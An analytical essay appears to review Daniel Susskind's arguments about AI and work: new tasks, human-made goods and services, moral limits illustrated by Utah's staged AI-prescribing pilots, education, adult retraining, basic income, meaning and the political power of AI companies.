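A more hopeful possibility is that new kinds of work for people keep appearing. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) models an economy in which firms automate old tasks and also create new ones in which people have the comparative advantage. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labor becomes cheaper. Firms then gain less from automating further and more from creating tasks for people, so employment and labor's share of income can stabilize again. Some historical evidence supports this. American employment grew by 17.5 percent between 1980 and 2007, and about half of that growth came from the faster growth of occupations with new job titles.

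The correction does not happen if capital is cheap enough relative to wages, because firms then automate everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the "horse equilibrium", after the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted that machines would replace workers as they had replaced horses. They think people can avoid it because people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. Susskind asks why the model should not apply to horses as well, and why nobody invented new tasks for horses when engines made them plentiful and cheap.

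People can learn an unfamiliar job and horses mostly cannot, but Acemoglu and Restrepo assume this advantage rather than derive it. AGI is a bigger problem for their model, in which only people can do a new task at first. Under Susskind's definition of AGI, machines would be better than people at the task from the day someone invented it. New tasks could therefore support wages for a long time before AGI, but once it arrived, the cost of a machine would cap the pay for new work as well as old.

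Trammell observes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that in every canonical model, labor's share of income falls toward zero once automation is advanced enough. The title suggests a possible exception. In economics, a luxury is something people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. If human work were a luxury in this sense, a very rich society might keep paying a lot for it. The ceiling on wages would not apply either, because a machine cannot supply something whose appeal is that a person made it.

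### When customers want a person

Susskind's preference limits depend on a distinction between a task's outcome and the process behind it. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling, but they also marvel that a person painted it. He calls this an aesthetic reason for wanting human work, and says it also applies to humbler things, such as hand-brewed coffee and hand-tailored suits.

Chess is Susskind's main example of an achievement reason. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments would survive and whether people would play chess at all. He put his hopes in teams of humans and machines, but these had no future, and people kept playing the ordinary game. At the end of 2022, when machines were far better than any human player, the *New York Times* reported that chess had not been so popular since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972. People enjoy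 watching someone excel by human standards. Susskind expects that they would be much less interested in a race between two humanoid robots than in one between the finest human athletes.

So people can still want to watch humans perform after machines become better, but that demand doesn't necessarily support many jobs. Most people who play chess do it for fun, and millions of spectators can follow the same few champions, so even a very popular game needs few professionals. Coffee and tailoring look more promising as sources of work, because each cup and suit takes up someone's time. But displaced workers would compete for these jobs, which would push down pay even without competition from machines.

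Susskind is skeptical of professionals who say their work is safe because it takes empathy. He thinks they often confuse how they have always worked with what their clients want. Shoppers wanted to pay for their groceries and taxpayers wanted a finished return, and automated checkouts and tax software provided these without empathy. Some people do want the empathy itself, which Susskind divides into cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what someone else feels, and affective empathy, the ability to feel it too. Machines are already better than people at parts of cognitive empathy, such as telling a smile of real joy from a polite one. He sees no progress in affective empathy and expects none unless machines become conscious in some sense. Someone who is dying may want more than competent care, and he thinks a machine cannot readily provide the rest.

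In reply, Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if an AI performed as well as the best in the world, was available at any hour, had perfect knowledge of the patient and never tired. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his model, the machine makes up for the missing touch by using more compute.

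The example of the child is persuasive because parents want the child to get well. It does not apply to the dying patient, who wants a particular kind of company that more compute could not provide. But demand also depends on what people believe. Lonely customers who become convinced that a chatbot feels for them may stop paying for a person who does, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

Susskind himself worries that preference limits could weaken as tastes change. He doubts that many people would insist on a human however much better the machine's results became. A patient might stay with a human doctor while the machine is slightly better and switch once it is much better. People may even come to prefer the machine's work. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program could compose like the great composers only if it had fought its way through life and felt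 joy, loneliness and grief. Susskind imagines listeners who value a machine's music because it draws on the whole of human experience, which no single composer could grasp. The switch to a machine doctor is more likely than this change in musical taste, because it requires only a big enough gap in results.

### When a person ought to decide

Many people think that a human being rather than a machine should fire a weapon, pass a serious criminal sentence or make a life-or-death medical decision, as a matter of right and wrong and not just preference. Susskind collects several reasons for this view. Followers of Kant hold that only rational creatures can exercise moral judgment and that a machine can at best copy it. Others say that only a person can answer for what happens. The philosopher John Tasioulas adds that there is solidarity in having one human being judge another, because both have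 a rational nature.

These arguments are about keeping a "human in the loop" for particular decisions. Susskind thinks that with AGI there is also the broader job of alignment, which is ensuring that a system able to act in many domains acts in line with human values. Most writers on alignment assume that humans ought to do this job. Susskind notes an exception in OpenAI's 2022 plan, whose last stage was to train AI systems to do alignment research.

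Susskind argues that moral limits on using machines will hold however good machines become only if they rest purely on process and give no weight to results. Doctors, for example, cannot fully explain their own diagnoses, and a machine may eventually give the clearer account. People who defend human decisions because humans can explain them would then have reason to prefer the machine. Any moral view that gives some weight to outcomes faces the same problem, since a machine's results could in principle become good enough to outweigh the other concerns. Susskind expects AGI to test even people who believe that only process matters.

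Few people ignore results altogether, so on this argument most moral limits are temporary. Responsibility seems to be the limit most likely to last, because a machine that makes fewer mistakes is still not answerable for the ones it makes.

### Prescribing in Utah

Society has long reserved prescribing medicine for people who can answer for it. Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, at prices starting from $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Physicians oversee the AI, but their role shrinks in stages (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician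 reviews them afterward, every day. In the last stage, a physician reviews a sample once a week. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

If morality required a physician's approval whatever the results, the 101st patient would have as strong a claim to it as the first. The stages make sense only if the physician is there to catch errors. Utah also argued from outcomes for an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* refers to less work for clinicians and better access for patients at the same standard of safety. The office also says that such agreements are not endorsements, and that it uses these 12-month trials to gather data on what AI does in practice.

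This fits Susskind's account of a limit that depends on outcomes, but acne cream is an easy case because hardly anyone thinks choosing one takes moral judgment. The pilot is therefore a poor guide to criminal sentencing or end-of-life decisions. It also does not yet involve a machine that is better than doctors. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, but agreement can show only that the AI is about as good as the clinicians.

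Doctors have resisted the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Good results could win over doctors who are worried about safety, but not those who believe that only a licensed human should be allowed to make the decision.

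The law may protect the physician's role longer than moral opinion does. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the software counts as a medical device that needs federal review, and whether anyone but a licensed human physician may prescribe the treatment.

Even a lasting rule requiring human oversight might not preserve much work. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians verify the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug, and the program then samples about 10 percent for safety review, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At that rate, a reviewer who spends as long on each prescription as before can oversee about ten times as many renewals.

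## What does he think governments and schools should prepare?

For the next few years, Susskind recommends more education. Governments took the same approach throughout the twentieth century, first getting more children into school and then sending more of them to university. In *Education*, a Gresham lecture from May, Susskind (2026) says he thinks this is still the best response to the frictional stage because it deals with the mismatch of skills. But he wants to change what people learn, how they learn it and at what age. He gives families similar advice in *What Should My Children Do?*, which came out in Britain in September 2026 and in the United States in November.

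### No skill is future-proof

In 2014 England became the first country to make coding compulsory in both primary and secondary schools, and many others followed. Michael Gove, the education secretary behind the reform, wanted every child to have the computing skills to succeed in the twenty-first century, but Susskind says the policy "barely prepared them for the next five years". When ChatGPT appeared, writing code was one of the things it did best. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had written 90 percent of its own code.

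Susskind concludes that nobody can identify valuable skills that AI will not learn for a long time, and that schools should instead prepare children for uncertainty. His other example is mathematics. On April 1, 2025, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, joked online that the chatbot Grok had solved a hard problem for him. In May 2026, Gowers advised mathematicians to sit down before reading his news that an OpenAI model had solved a famous geometry problem.

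One bad forecast about coding doesn't prove that every such forecast will fail. Children who started learning to code at five in 2014 are only about 17 now, so few have yet tried to earn a living from it. But large technology companies helped draw up England's computing curriculum, and if they could not predict what would happen, a head teacher is unlikely to do better.

In *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI*, the economist Richard Murnane (2026) accepts the advice against career forecasting, although he co-wrote the 2003 paper on routine tasks that Susskind criticizes. He thinks children who follow their interests will probably be happier adults, which would be a good reason for the advice even if forecasts were reliable.

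Murnane is less convinced when Susskind disputes Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will make soft skills more important. He grants that AI companions now mimic empathy impressively, but says Ben Weidmann and David Deming have shown that communication and teamwork continue to serve people well as AI develops. Their paper dates from 2020 and studied teams of people, so it is weak evidence of what those skills will be worth when software does much of the team's work. Murnane's better argument is that people will need soft skills to debate how to use AI, because they will have to persuade one another whatever the machines can do.

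Susskind's one forecast about jobs, in a passage that Murnane quotes, is that care work, teaching, nursing and the arts will gain economic value if AGI arrives, because they involve a human being. This fits poorly with his advice to stop looking for safe careers.

### With AI and without it

Susskind wants schools to start with literacy, numeracy and critical thinking. He argues that people will need these basic skills to learn whatever advanced skills turn out to be valuable, even though machines can already do much of what people use the basic ones for. He calls teaching them a "no-regret strategy", a term from game theory for a choice that is worthwhile however the future turns out.

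He worries that pupils will lose these skills if they can always ask a chatbot. Average scores in the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds began to fall after 2009, and tests of adults show a similar decline. Susskind presents this as an existing trend that AI may make worse. The fall began long before ChatGPT, so it can't be evidence of harm from language models.

His second priority is the critical use of AI. He would give it a third of teaching time, from primary school to professional training. Students would learn to get good work out of a system and to notice when it makes things up. He cites a collection of almost 1,500 legal cases that featured material AI had invented. In his 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said the fraction comes from his time teaching economics at Oxford, where he spent a third of his first-year students' time on mathematical methods,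 which they then used in every branch of the subject.

But skill with a particular kind of AI may not last as mathematical methods do. Susskind has just warned against betting on coding, and giving a third of the timetable to the new lessons carries a similar risk. They would also have to replace something. The critical-thinking part of the course should stay useful longer, because checking a source or testing an argument doesn't depend on which chatbot wrote it.

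The two priorities also conflict, because a pupil who lets AI write an essay gets less practice at writing. The interviewer asked whether schools should go back to pen and paper until pupils had mastered the basics. Susskind replied that teachers should set harder work instead. His book leaves more room for pen and paper. He argues there that children should learn to work both with and without AI, and that schools should test both. He takes this rule from the Cockcroft report, a 1982 British inquiry into mathematics teaching that considered what to do about calculators.

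The Irish Times' review, *What Should My Children Do? by Daniel Susskind* (2026), notes that Susskind "leans heavily" on the calculator as a comparison for AI. The comparison works well for exams, because a pupil who expects a test without AI has a reason to practice without it, but it works less well in other ways. Susskind himself warned in May that people can't rely on AI's answers as they can on a calculator's. A calculator also does only one part of the syllabus, whereas a language model can attempt nearly all of it. Schools would therefore have to decide, subject by subject, what a child must still be able to do alone, and the 1982 report is no guide to that for history or English.

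### Tutors, simulators and adult students

Susskind would improve how people learn by giving every student a tutor. In the early 1980s the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that an average student with one-to-one tuition did better than 98 percent of students in an ordinary classroom. Few schools can afford that many human tutors, but software costs far less. Susskind's example is Khanmigo, a chatbot that helps students as they work through Khan Academy's online lessons. He says the latest systems explain ideas better than many teachers he has watched, himself included. Simon Usborne of *The Guardian*, quoted in Penguin Random House's *What Should My Children Do?*, thought the book covered this use of AI well.

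But Bloom studied human tutors, and Susskind's case for AI tutors rests mostly on his own impressions. Human tutors also make students turn up and keep trying. A bored 14-year-old may just ask a chatbot for the answer, unlike an economist who will question it for hours to understand a growth model.

Susskind would also use simulation more in training. Astronauts and nuclear plant managers practice on simulators before doing the real job, while junior lawyers spend years assembling and reviewing documents. He suggests that they could argue simulated cases against AI opponents in front of an AI judge. This might replace the training that juniors now get from routine work, but a firm that no longer needs them to review documents would still need another reason to hire and pay them.

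The biggest change Susskind wants is for adults to be able to retrain as seriously as they once studied. An American state spends about $18,000 a year on a child's public schooling, or $234,000 between the ages of five and 18. Adults receive an average of about $10 a year through state-funded programs, or less than $500 by the age of 65. Even in Singapore, which he considers the most ambitious country in this respect, people over 40 get a one-off training credit worth only about $3,000.

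Adult education is the strongest part of his plan because it fits his argument about uncertainty. A college that retrains a 45-year-old can look at this year's vacancies, while a school that prepares a five-year-old for a particular job has to guess what employers will want in 15 years or more. But Susskind calls adult education today "a complete mess", so money alone won't be enough.

Susskind now advises the British government on such matters. According to IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, the government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026, supported by an independent expert panel. He sits on the panel with the economist Diane Coyle and representatives of employers and trade unions. Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government’s new AI and Future of Work Unit* describes its task as providing evidence on AI's effects on the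 economy and labor market, so that ministers know when to bring in new policies.

The same announcement covered a £27 million scheme that offers every adult free courses in using AI at work. Sessions can take about 20 minutes, and people who finish the program receive a virtual badge. If all the money went on courses, it would come to roughly 50p per British adult. The scheme may be a useful introduction, but it is far from the retraining Susskind has in mind.

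### Steering AI toward helping workers

Even very good education would solve only part of the problem. It can give people skills, but it doesn't move them to where the jobs are or make them willing to take work that clashes with their identity. It helps still less in the structural stage, when there are too few jobs. If 100 people compete for 80 jobs, training can change which 20 miss out, but it doesn't create more jobs.

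Governments might delay that stage by influencing what companies build. Susskind compares technological progress to a sailing boat, whose crew can choose its direction as well as its speed. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said the effective American tax rate on hiring a worker had been higher than the rate on using a machine every year since 1981. This difference encourages companies to replace people with machines, and governments could change it.

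Some economists are more confident in steering than Susskind is. Murnane cites a 2025 article in *The Atlantic* by David Autor and James Manyika, who think AI's effect on jobs will depend on whether developers design it to enhance workers' skills or to replace them. They expect AI that enhances skills to produce the best results in many kinds of work. Susskind sees some merit in steering, but he told Acemoglu in 2024 that he doubted anyone could tell in advance which technologies would help workers.

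His doubt is a good objection to subsidies for worker-friendly AI, since an official would have to pick the right projects. It is a much weaker objection to tax reform, because a government can tax workers and machines more equally without predicting what any particular machine will do.

Even if steering succeeds, it may leave some people behind. The Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey told a UK Parliament committee that AI which augments work would not necessarily benefit everyone. Digital technology helped turn bank employees into relationship managers, but banks then had no use for a teller who could only handle cash. That complicates Susskind's favorite example of a machine that complemented workers, because the growing number of tellers doesn't show what happened to the original tellers.

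Susskind also asks why governments should protect work at all. Many people dislike their jobs, and a country might find other ways to share out income. Whether a world with less work would be welcome depends on how well governments handle four problems he described in his April lecture: distribution, contribution, meaning and power.

### Income and contribution without a job

Most people live on what they earn, so a shortage of work would leave many without enough income. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind proposed a larger state that would tax those who gained most from automation and share out the proceeds. It would pay a conditional basic income, a regular payment that, unlike a universal basic income, would require people without paid work to contribute to the community in some other way.

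The condition was his answer to the problem of contribution. Taxpayers support one another partly because they believe everyone is contributing, and many countries pay benefits only to people who are looking for a job. That requirement makes no sense if there are not enough jobs. Susskind thinks economists and politicians spend far too little time on this problem compared with distribution.

He was still making the connection in 2024. Recall's *Stanford ECON295/CS323 I 2024 I A World Without Work, Daniel Susskind*, a machine-generated summary of a Stanford lecture, reports that he discussed taxing assets or technology to fund programs such as a basic income, and the concern that a universal basic income might undermine solidarity. In May 2026 Susskind again called for a "big state of distribution", which would share out income and leave production alone. He also wanted people to have opportunities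 to do valuable unpaid work. He did not mention any kind of basic income, the scheme that had previously linked these two aims.

Acemoglu rejects this approach. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, Susskind (2023) quotes remarks from 2019 in which Acemoglu called shared prosperity based mainly on redistribution "a fantasy" and said that no society had achieved it by redistribution alone. The historical record supports him, but it comes from economies in which most adults could earn a living. If wages collapsed, the alternative to redistribution would be poverty. Deciding what to tax is harder, because income tax on wages would bring in less just as more people needed support. The money would have to come from the owners of machines, who can move their capital abroad or lobby against the tax.

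To apply the condition, somebody has to decide whether activities such as looking after a grandchild or writing poems that nobody reads count as contributions. Officials would also have to check that people had done what they promised. A universal payment avoids both tasks, but gives taxpayers no assurance that recipients are doing their share.

### Do people need work for a meaningful life?

In a 2023 paper published by the Brookings Institution, Susskind examines the common claim that work gives people meaning as well as money. The surveys he cites have mixed results. When researchers asked adults in 17 advanced economies what gave their lives meaning, 25 percent mentioned their occupation or career, and work was among the three most common topics in 12 of the countries. In the United States, almost 70 percent of workers were either not engaged in their work or actively disengaged, and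 only half said their job gave them a sense of identity. In Britain, almost 40 percent of people thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world.

Studies of unemployment make work look more important. After a flax mill closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal, three-quarters of the families had nobody in work by 1932. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the villagers grew apathetic. They borrowed fewer library books despite having more free time, and the men walked more slowly. Other researchers have found that losing a job lowers life satisfaction substantially, even after allowing for the lost income.

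Susskind replies that these people lost their jobs in societies built around work. If most adults had no job, he suggests, they might find meaning in whatever they did instead. He concludes that work can be enough to give a life meaning but is not necessary for it. He may be right, since many people already find purpose in caring for relatives or volunteering. But unemployment was normal in Marienthal, and the villagers still lost heart.

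A universal basic income and a job guarantee, under which the state creates jobs for people who need them, both replace lost income. Susskind argues that people who think meaning depends on work will tend to prefer the guarantee, and that those who expect people to find meaning elsewhere will prefer the basic income. His paper doesn't choose between them. The British program he now advises starts from a firmer view of work. Its guiding principles, listed in Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and Future of Work panel*, include recognizing that "work is fundamental to human dignity".

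Susskind thinks AI makes it hard for the state to stay neutral about what makes a life meaningful, as many liberals say it should. Philosophers as different as John Rawls and Robert Nozick assumed that the labor market would offer enough variety for people to choose work that suited them. Without enough jobs, people would lose that choice. In his 2020 book, Susskind suggested "leisure policies" to help people use their free time well, and in May 2026 he raised the idea again, but only as a question. He has not worked out how a government could encourage some kinds of leisure without telling people how to live. Parks and libraries would be easier to defend than penalties for watching too much television.

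### The companies' political power

The last problem is the political power of the companies that build AI. Competition law lets regulators identify companies that abuse their economic power and, if necessary, break them up. In the April lecture, recorded by Gresham College, Susskind said there was nothing comparable for companies that threaten liberty, social justice or democracy. In *A World Without Work*, he had proposed a new authority to oversee their political power. In May he described the same gap but did not repeat the proposal.

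A competition regulator can look at prices and market shares, but people disagree about what counts as a threat to democracy and how to measure it. A government that wanted to punish a company for carrying its critics' views would also be tempted to use an authority with broad power to judge such threats. Narrower rules, such as requiring platforms to disclose how they rank political material, would be a safer start, though they would leave much of the companies' influence untouched.

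He now calls most clearly for preparation. In April he complained that the world spends almost nothing on understanding AI's effects later in the century compared with what it spends on building the technology. He has edited a collection of economists' essays, *The Digitalist Papers: The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), and says very few politicians or business leaders take a lasting shortage of work seriously. More research would help with the tax base and adult training, where governments can compare results. It would help less with the power of the companies building AI, because they may become harder to tax or regulate while governments wait for better evidence.
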